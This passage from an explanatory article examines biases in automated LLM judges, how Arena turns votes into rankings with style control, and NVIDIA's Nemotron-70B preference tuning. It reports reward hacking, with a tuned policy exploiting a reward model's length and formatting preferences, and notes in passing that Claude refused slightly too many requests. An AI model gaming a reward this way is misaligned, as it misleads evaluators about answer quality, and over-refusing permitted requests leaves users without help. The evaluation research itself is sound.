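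Many newer judges still favour formatted answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which chat sites display as headings, lists and bold text. Five judges compared the versions in both orders between April and June 2025. For a sample of 30 pairs, two people also chose the version they would rather read and use.

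| | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Llama rated about a quarter of the pairs as ties, while the two people had to choose. When it chose, Llama picked markdown over prose 96% of the time. GPT-4o picked markdown 57% of the time, the same as the people.

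One of the two people was Soumik, and two people can't represent readers in general. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what guessing would produce, so they showed no shared preference that the judges could have matched. The margin of error with 30 pairs is at least 13 points, but the gap between 57% and 97% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

The preference also depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown for every mathematics question, in both orders. On creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o tended to prefer prose. Soumik accepts that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, which would make some of the preference reasonable.

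Gemini 2.5 is one of Arena-Hard v2.0's original judges, so the finding matters for current scores, particularly when developers leave style control off.

Newer judges differ more on length. Soumik paired 50 answers averaging 64 words with padded versions averaging 178 words, which were supposed to add detail but no new facts. Llama chose the longer version in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12 more. GPT-4o was almost neutral. Only Claude Sonnet 4 showed any preference for concise answers, choosing the shorter version in six more pairs. That margin could easily be chance, and the preference disappeared when Claude had to reason step by step first. All the judges chose a complete answer over the same answer cut to about 40% of its length at least 88% of the time, so none of them simply disliked length.

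Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations of about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges. These included Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini 2.5 models, which had clearly favoured padding in Soumik's test. Ordinary pairs of answers differ in many ways besides length, and those differences can hide a preference for length that appears when the content stays the same. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of instructions and caution against concluding that the length problem is solved.

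### Answer order and repeated runs

A judge may favour the answer it reads first or the one it reads second. If an unbiased judge sees every pair in both orders, it should pick each position half the time. Norman and colleagues measured how far judges deviated from half. The deviation was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. With Qwen as judge, one position won about 69% of the time.

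Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again. Repeatability doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues more generally that neither a judge's reliability nor its validity limits the other.

Soumik found almost no position bias in any judge, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but he measured it with two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Order matters more when the answers differ and the choice is hard. In Norman and colleagues' tests, reversing the order changed a typical judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs in JudgeBench, the harder test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, changing fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

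When a benchmark shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, the judge's preference for one position mostly cancels out. It still pulls every model's score towards 50%, which makes models harder to tell apart but doesn't favour any one of them.

An automated judge can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same two answers to each of 50 Arena-Hard prompts ten times, with its randomness setting at zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of prompts. All ten runs agreed on 40 prompts, and on the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The same model won overall in every run.

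Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found more variation in two small OpenAI judges. Each judge compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of its verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict for that pair. This figure is higher partly because the study deliberately used answers that were close in quality and a higher randomness setting. The study also changed the order of the answers between runs, so the figure includes the effect of position. The typical pair varied much less, with a median of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other.

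When the same judges rated each answer separately, the average ratings in a pair differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that forcing a choice can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. That is plausible for the pairs where the verdict kept changing, but each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three pairs in ten, and those pairs probably had a real difference that didn't show up in the ratings. Human annotators in NVIDIA's data also often showed a consistent preference between answers with equal ratings.

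Random changes largely average out over hundreds of prompts, though they matter when two models are close. A preference for markdown shifts the results in the same direction every time, so adding prompts doesn't remove it.

### Favouring its own family

A judge may also prefer answers from its own model or others in the same family. This is hard to measure because the related model may have written the better answer. Soumik gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the same 50 questions, with matching instructions about depth and style, and had all five judges compare the results. The judges' preferences varied and didn't consistently follow their own families. He later added 100 pairs involving GPT-4o and Llama, so that each of those had 50 pairs with an answer from its own family. Fifty pairs are enough to detect only a strong preference, of roughly 64% or more.

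Using a more capable judge may not reduce self-preference. Soumik cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that found no strong correlation between a judge's capability and its self-preference.

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares every entrant's answers with its own. If it favours its own writing, this self-preference would lower most entrants' scores but by itself would have little effect on the ranking. A model tuned to write like GPT-4 Turbo, though, would lose less than the others and so rise in the ranking.

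### Repairs and their measured effects

Soumik tested several repairs on 400 comparisons sampled from MT-Bench, with human preferences as the labels, and 200 from *LLMBar*, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Judging in both orders means keeping a verdict if it is the same both times and otherwise calling a tie. The rubric has the judge score five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. The reasoning repair has the judge analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict. The last column shows all three repairs combined.

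The first number in each cell is the percentage of MT-Bench labels that the judge matched, and the second is the percentage for LLMBar.

| Judge | No repair | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
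| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Judging each pair of answers in both orders helped every judge a little on MT-Bench but hurt every judge on LLMBar, mostly because merging the two verdicts produces more ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench sample a tie, so an extra tie is often right. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake. Arena-Hard avoids this problem by keeping both verdicts separate. Feuer and colleagues found that using both orders had very little effect on Arena-Hard's scores, despite doubling the number of judgments.

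Having the judge reason before answering was the safest fix, since it never lowered agreement on either test. The gain was large only for Claude, at 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar. Without reasoning, Claude called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench sample. Reasoning reduced this to 4%, so some of its gain on LLMBar may come from choosing a winner more often.

The rubric alone made little difference on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify 600 question-and-answer pairs by accuracy. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely affected their accuracy.

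Combining the repairs gave the highest agreement with people on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71% this way, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per comparison. The same combination lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points, to little better than chance.

A repair could raise a judge's agreement with people without reducing its preference for formatting. Soumik measured that preference as the share of pairs where the judge chose markdown minus the share where it chose prose. The combined repair raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Having the judge reason before choosing lowered the preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it remained strong. None of the repairs consistently reduced the preference for longer answers. Soumik recommends putting all answers into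 the same format before judging, but he didn't test how well this works.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random variation in a judge's verdict, but it can't correct a preference that the judge shows every time. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the verdict from 50 runs 95% of the time.

A panel of different judges might reduce bias if their preferences differ enough to cancel out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, but mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable result. Panels are also less useful against preferences that most judges share. Four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, strongly favoured markdown, so a majority vote among them would usually favour it too.

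## How human votes become a ranking, with and without style

On Arena, the person who types the prompt also judges the answers. Suppose the tenant asks about the deposit, and two anonymous models reply side by side, one with the long answer and one with the short. The tenant can choose either answer or call a tie, and chooses the long one.

Arena doesn't count every vote. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. It also caps the number of votes on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10%. Since September 2025 it has excluded users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. No filter checks whether the winning answer was correct, so the tenant's vote counts in full despite the wrong deadline.

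### From votes to points

Arena's Bradley-Terry fit gives each chat model a single score for all its answers. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The fit finds the scores at which each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number of wins. Models that were never compared directly still end up on one scale through shared opponents. Arena's *FAQ* compares the system to the Elo ratings of chess players. Arena's fit uses all the votes at once, whereas Elo ratings change after every game and depend on the order of the games.

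On the published scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For models with scores $S_A$ and $S_B$,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Predicted share of votes | Direct votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | about 29,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 45 |

The last column gives the number of votes between the two models needed to distinguish a share of that size from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level.

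On the main leaderboard, these shares count each tie as half a win. Arena also publishes a ranking without ties, which leaves out about 24% of the leading models' votes. With that many ties, a 64% share could consist of 52 wins, 24 ties and 24 losses in every 100 votes, and the stronger model would have won 68% of the decisive ones. The gaps between models are therefore slightly wider without ties. In one pair of rankings, first and fourth place were 24 points apart without ties and 19 points apart with them.

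The tenant's vote barely changes the scores. Suppose the model that wrote the long answer has 1,450 points and 10,000 votes, and its opponent has 1,470 points. The formula gave the long answer's model a 47% chance of winning, so it has won 0.53 more votes than expected. If most of its opponents are about equally strong, its score rises by about 0.04 points. A new model with only 1,000 votes would gain about ten times as much.

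### Ranks and overlapping intervals

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models. Two Google models ranked highest, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon 7 points behind. The formula predicts that Carbon would get 51% of the votes against Argon. The top fifteen models were within 34 points of one another, so the first would be expected to get only 55% of the votes against the fifteenth.

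A version of Arena's leaderboard from shortly before includes the confidence intervals:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3 to 10 |

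Arena used to rank a model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so models could share a rank. Now Arena gives each model a unique rank based on its score, and the *rank spread* shows the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. Muse Wonder's interval ends at 1517, where Argon's begins, so Muse Wonder could be first. Claude Opus 5.5's interval ends at 1513, below both Google intervals, so its best possible rank is third.

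Two models can differ in quality even if their intervals overlap. Argon is 11 points ahead of Muse Wonder, and the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points if their errors are independent, so a direct test would put Argon ahead. The rank spread is more conservative, which is reasonable for a site that compares hundreds of models at once.

Arena calculated its intervals by bootstrapping until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same results with far less computing. It also began giving less weight to battles that appear often, so that older models with many votes don't dominate the fit. This reweighting widened the intervals.

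### What happens without two votes

An earlier Arena leaderboard was even closer at the top. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), from MIT and IBM, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Removing just two of the 57,477 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

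GPT-4-0125-preview had lost both votes to a far weaker model, once on packaging Python code and once on ideas for C++ projects. (The paper is inconsistent about which version was originally first, but removing a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved up from second.) The formula gives the most influence to surprising results, and these were very surprising. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it strongly favoured the GPT-4 answer both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention.

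Lower boundaries were just as close. Removing one vote swapped tenth and eleventh place, and removing a different one swapped twentieth and twenty-first.

On MT-Bench, where 58 expert annotators judged the answers, changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The researchers credit the experts and the carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also had only six models, and the share of votes needed to change the leader depends heavily on the size of its lead. A clear gap between the top two models, GPT-4 and Claude v1, could account for much of the difference.

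Several results from the same study suggest that removing two votes changed the Chatbot Arena leader because of a near-tie. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the votes, or about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Finding the two votes that changed it took a deliberate search. When they excluded one of the two GPT-4 previews, changing the leader required removing 38 votes. That is still only 0.07% of the total, so the places just below weren't secure either.

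They also ranked basketball teams from historical NBA results, where 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the leader. Basketball results don't depend on voters' judgment, so a ranking can be this fragile even when every result is correct.

The two votes are a reason to doubt that first place proves a model is better. Broderick herself warns that such a leader may not consistently outperform the others in use. Large gaps are much safer. In November 2026, a handful of votes could not have reversed Gemini 4 Carbon's 222-point lead over Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model. A lead of that size predicts that Gemini will win 78% of the votes between them.

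### Adding style to the regression

More votes can settle a near-tie, but they can't correct for voters' preference for long or heavily formatted answers.

This became a public issue in summer 2024, when GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed the result to GPT-4o mini's distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests.

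That August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added four measurements to the Bradley-Terry regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. The probability that a voter prefers A becomes

$$\sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

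β is a model's strength, each $z$ is a difference in style, and each γ is the weight of that difference. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together, but the ranking uses only the strengths. The regression can separate the two because the same model's answers vary in style from one prompt to the next. If a model does better when its answer is longer, the regression attributes part of its success to length.

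Each $z$ starts as the difference between the two answers' measurements, divided by their total. A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then put the four measurements on a common scale so their weights could be compared.

| Included in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
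| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal opponent wins 56% of votes. This adds about 43 points to its score, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. One extra unit of lists adds about 5 points, one of headings about 4, and one of bold text about 3.

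Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points, and its answers are one unit longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length. The remaining lead of 27 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of 54%.

The weight for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added answer length to the regression. Long answers tend to have more lists, so the original weight partly reflected the effect of length.

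These were the ranks of some of the models before and after controlling for all four features:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

ChatGPT-4o-latest kept first place, so style couldn't have been the only reason for its lead. Grok-2 mini fell furthest, and controlling for either length or formatting alone put it in fifteenth place. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS controlled only for length but eight when it controlled only for formatting.

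### Style control in 2026

Style control is now the default on the text leaderboard. Arena publishes the history of its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025, it made the version without style control the default for search, because style affected votes differently there and Arena wanted to study those effects first.

Style control still moves some models a long way in the rankings. In late October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 42nd on Arena's ranking without style control. About four weeks later, it was 95th on the default ranking, which applies style control. Claude 3 Opus rose from 291st to 268th between the same two rankings. Models added between the two dates probably account for only a few of the places Gemini lost.

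Arena also uses the regression to correct for things other than style. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats with one model into battles between two, and in May it began counting those votes. In these battles, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation, so Arena added a term to the regression for each.

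### What the correction removes and what it leaves

The length weight measures how much more often longer answers win, whether or not the extra text is useful. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that on a reasoning question, for example, a written explanation can make an answer both longer and better. If 0.10 of the 0.249 weight came from useful content, a model with answers one unit longer would lose about 17 points that it deserved.

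Refusals can cause the opposite error. A refusal is usually short and often loses, so the regression may attribute part of the loss to length and raise the refusing model's score to compensate. AlpacaEval's length correction had a similar weakness with very short answers.

Arena also uses one length weight for every model and prompt in a ranking, although some prompts need longer answers. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. Without them, the style-controlled score is an estimate of how models would rank if style were equal, and the original score better reflects which answers people chose.

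Voters also respond to tone, which the four measurements don't cover. In a later analysis, Arena added the number of emojis and had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify each model's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a model to insult them as a joke.

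A positive tone kept its advantage when the regression included tone and emojis but not formatting. With all the features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Arena planned to add this control to every category, but the leaderboard history it later released has no separate version that uses it.

Even a tone control would miss some of what might persuade the tenant. It could adjust for the sympathetic opening, and style control already counts the bold text around the 30-day deadline, but neither measures how confidently the answer gives the wrong date. A five-step tone scale also can't separate flattery from deserved encouragement, since calling a plan excellent would count as very positive whether the plan was good or bad.

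## Nemotron-70B: first on three benchmarks, twenty-sixth after style control

In October 2024 NVIDIA released Nemotron-70B, a chat model that led three automated benchmarks. Three weeks later it was ninth in Arena's human ranking, and 26th once Arena controlled for style. NVIDIA published most of what went into the model, from its annotators' instructions to the settings of the final run, so readers can trace where those different results came from.

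### The tuning run

Training started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was already a tuned chat model, so the experiment measures what a further round of preference tuning adds. It used the roughly 10,000 prompts in HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset used to train NVIDIA's reward model. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The policy generated four answers to each prompt, and REINFORCE used the average net reward of the other three as each answer's baseline.

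Wang and colleagues tried four learning rates and two values of β, 0.1 and 0.01, and saved a copy of the model every five steps. They chose a β of 0.01 and the copy from step 95. Each step used at most 64 prompts, so that copy had trained on no more than about 6,100, less than one pass through the data. The run took the equivalent of 64 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

A β of 0.01 is a weak penalty for a reward model whose scores span more than 30 points. Under the exact solution, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The 95-step run presumably ended well short of that solution, so stopping early probably limited the policy's change more than the penalty did.

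With the same reward model, REINFORCE raised the Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0, while PPO raised it only to 58.6, a gain within the margin of error. DPO on the annotators' pairs gave a score of about 53. Wang and colleagues found REINFORCE much better than PPO at raising the reward, although it sampled four times as many answers per step.

### The claim of 1 October

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Characters per MT-Bench answer |
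|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (start) | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| Nemotron-70B | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 69.3 | 39.3 | 8.49 | 1,665 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 79.2 | 52.4 | 8.81 | 1,620 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.3 | 57.5 | 8.74 | 1,752 |

On the model card, NVIDIA announced that as of 1 October 2024 the model was first on all three benchmarks, "edging out strong frontier models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet". (For AlpacaEval, this meant first among the verified entries.)

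The lead is clear only on Arena-Hard, where Nemotron-70B finished almost six points above both rivals and the confidence intervals don't overlap. On AlpacaEval it tied with GPT-4o, since its 0.1-point lead is far smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points on each score. MT-Bench has only 160 answers, and NVIDIA had also used it to decide which copy of the model to keep. Choosing the best of many noisy scores this way tends to make the reported score a little too high.

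All three benchmarks used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so the three first places are not independent. Wang and colleagues noted that people generally considered GPT-4 Turbo weaker than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that it might not be able to evaluate answers at their level. They acknowledged that such scores may not show how their model compares with frontier systems in diverse uses. NVIDIA left this caveat off the model card.

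The comparison also omitted OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, both released on 12 September 2024. They average 0.791 and 0.775 in Stanford AIMS Lab's database of Arena-Hard verdicts, well above Nemotron-70B's 0.715. If they joined the leaderboard after 1 October, NVIDIA's claim was correct that day but soon outdated.

Nemotron-70B's answers were 27% longer than the starting model's. Wang and colleagues took its high length-controlled score on AlpacaEval as a sign that the extra text was meaningful. The score does suggest that length alone didn't produce the gain, but AlpacaEval's correction doesn't adjust for formatting.

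### Style control on Arena-Hard and Arena

Arena-Hard's developers soon released style-controlled scores. In the 14 October list, a copy of which is on the index site Ecosyste.ms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is first with 82.0. Nemotron-70B is seventh, directly below a GPT-4o model that scored 71.0. Nemotron-70B had led Claude by 5.8 points before style control and now trailed it by at least 11.

NVIDIA's model card describes the three benchmarks as predictive of Arena scores, and NVIDIA later added the model's Arena result. On 24 October 2024, Nemotron-70B had 1267 points, give or take 7, and ranked ninth, or 26th with style control. Both ranks are from the same day, so newer models can't explain the difference.

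In Arena's figures from that August, style control lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fourth place, 22 places above Nemotron-70B's ranking two months later. It is unlikely that enough new models arrived in between to explain the gap.

Ninth place in a ranking by human voters was still a strong result for an open model with 70 billion parameters. NVIDIA gave no Arena score for the Llama model it started from, so we can't tell from the votes how much of that popularity Llama already had. But the 29-point rise on Arena-Hard is far too large to be noise, and the human ranking makes it unlikely that the tuned answers do well only when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge.

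Nemotron-70B's fall to 26th after style control shows that style accounted for part of its popularity. It doesn't show that tuning made the answers worse, because the ranking compares Nemotron-70B with other companies' models, not with the model NVIDIA started from. Style control can also remove credit for helpful text.

NVIDIA's favourite example shows how hard it is to separate style from substance. Many people were then testing chatbots by asking how many r's there are in "strawberry". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both Llama models and the versions tuned with DPO and PPO all answered two. Nemotron-70B began with "A sweet question!", wrote out the ten letters as a numbered list, and gave the correct answer, three, partly in bold. The greeting and bold text are decoration, but the list probably helped the model count, since it could draw on each letter it had written. Arena's regression would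 adjust for the list, the bold text and the extra length in the same way. NVIDIA picked this one question, so it is weak evidence of how often the extra text helped.

### Where the style came from

NVIDIA encouraged some of the style deliberately. It told its annotators to consider four things in order of priority: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. If the prompt didn't ask for a particular format, they were to prefer the better-formatted answer. They could rate an answer "much better" for a major difference in readability and formatting, the same rating as for a correct answer over an incorrect one. The scaled loss then gave such a pair three times the weight of a pair rated slightly better.

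The instructions also told annotators to penalise irrelevant information and to pick the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the annotators' written reasons, and found that 61% discussed correctness or completeness and 13.5% discussed how well structured an answer was.

The reward model nevertheless gave style too much weight. RM-Bench tests for this by varying the length and formatting of its right and wrong answers. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward model used to train Nemotron-70B chose the right answer 92.5% of the time when style favoured it, but only 43.1% of the time, worse than chance, when style favoured the wrong one. Given the two replies to the tenant, such a reward model could easily score the one with the wrong deadline in bold higher.

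### Knowledge, mathematics and coding

If tuning had damaged the model, tests with known answers might have detected it. Wang and colleagues ran three of these before and after:

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.6 | 90.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 80.5 | 83.5 |

The largest of the three changes, on HumanEval, is about five of its 164 problems, so none of them is good evidence of improvement or decline. This is a better outcome than in Feuer and colleagues' experiments, where DPO lowered world knowledge each time.

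NVIDIA did not report these tests for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the tuned model scored so close to the starting Llama model that any gap between Llama and those systems must have stayed about the same. Beating both on Arena-Hard is therefore no evidence that the tuned model caught up with them in knowledge or mathematics. NVIDIA warns in the model card that it hadn't tuned the model for specialised domains such as mathematics.

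### HelpSteer3 and answers three times as long

In 2025 NVIDIA repeated the experiment with a newer starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a new dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tuned this model with three reward models: Nemotron-70B's, one trained on the English part of the new data, and one trained on the multilingual part. They again used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, and this time they measured formatting as well as length. The last two columns are averages per Arena-Hard answer.

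| Model | Arena-Hard | WildBench | Characters | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (start) | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 | 0.6 |
| Tuned with Nemotron-70B's reward model | 80.7 | 58.9 | 3,558 | 2.5 |
| Tuned with the multilingual reward model | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 | 1.3 |
| Tuned with the English reward model | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.3 | 59.3 | – | – |
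| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 79.2 | 54.7 | – | – |

Training with Nemotron-70B's reward model made answers only 18% longer but quadrupled the headings and more than doubled the bold text. If the original run changed Llama 3.1 similarly, that would help explain why Nemotron-70B did so well on AlpacaEval, which corrects only for length, and fell so many places on Arena once style control also corrected for formatting.

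Tuning with the multilingual reward model raised every score without making answers longer, and with slightly less bold text and fewer list items. So preference tuning can raise an automated judge's scores without adding length. Tuning with the English reward model gained 17 points more on Arena-Hard, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of that came from style, because the two reward models' training data also differed in prompts and annotators.

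With the English reward model, the average Arena-Hard answer grew to more than three times its original length, or around 1,700 words. In the reward model's training data, preferred answers were only 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones. The researchers suspect that the policy exploited this preference for length far beyond the differences in that data. The English reward model was still better than Nemotron-70B's at choosing the right answer on RM-Bench when style favoured the wrong one (63.5% against 43.1%). A good result on that test evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy trained with the reward model will keep its answers short.

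In one sample, the tuned model answers the folk-tune request from the Arena-Hard comparison and adds a guide to the notation, an explanation of the melody, a list of software and five tips for composers. The researchers argue that this may help beginners and that readers can skip what they don't need. But the guide has mistakes that beginners are the least likely to notice. It states that an apostrophe raises a note by a semitone rather than an octave, and it calls the final half note a whole note.

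The English version beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both about a year old by then, on Arena-Hard, WildBench and MT-Bench, though it remained well behind GPT-4o on WildBench's data-analysis tasks. NVIDIA had replaced AlpacaEval with WildBench because many recent models could answer AlpacaEval's simple prompts well. The switch also dropped the only length-corrected score NVIDIA had used in its earlier comparison, just as answer length tripled.

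### Yes-or-no feedback

The method in *RLBFF* was partly an attempt to stop reward models from rewarding features such as length. It uses binary flexible feedback, which consists of yes-or-no judgments on many different principles, extracted by a language model from annotators' written comments. If a comment on the long reply to the tenant praised its clear steps but noted the wrong deadline, the model would extract "clarity: yes" and "accuracy: no". The researchers kept a principle only if all the annotators of an answer had made similar points about it, which reduced the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000.

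The reward model then judges one principle at a time, and the reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

where the probabilities are the model's own for each verdict. The policy doesn't know which principle it will face, so it can't simply optimise for one. This should make it harder for good formatting to compensate for a wrong fact, provided that the annotator noticed the fact was wrong. On RM-Bench, the version that reasons before its verdict scored 88.9% when style favoured the right answer and 83.4% when it favoured the wrong one, a much smaller drop than for NVIDIA's earlier reward models.

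NVIDIA used this reward model to tune Qwen3-32B, an open model, and compared it with three systems from early 2025:

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (start) | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.57 |
| Tuned with a Bradley-Terry reward model | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.38 |
| Tuned with yes-or-no feedback | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.33 |
| o3-mini | 9.26 | 50.0 | 71.64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 8.93 | 54.2 | 65.45 |
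| DeepSeek R1 | 9.49 | 57.4 | 64.24 |

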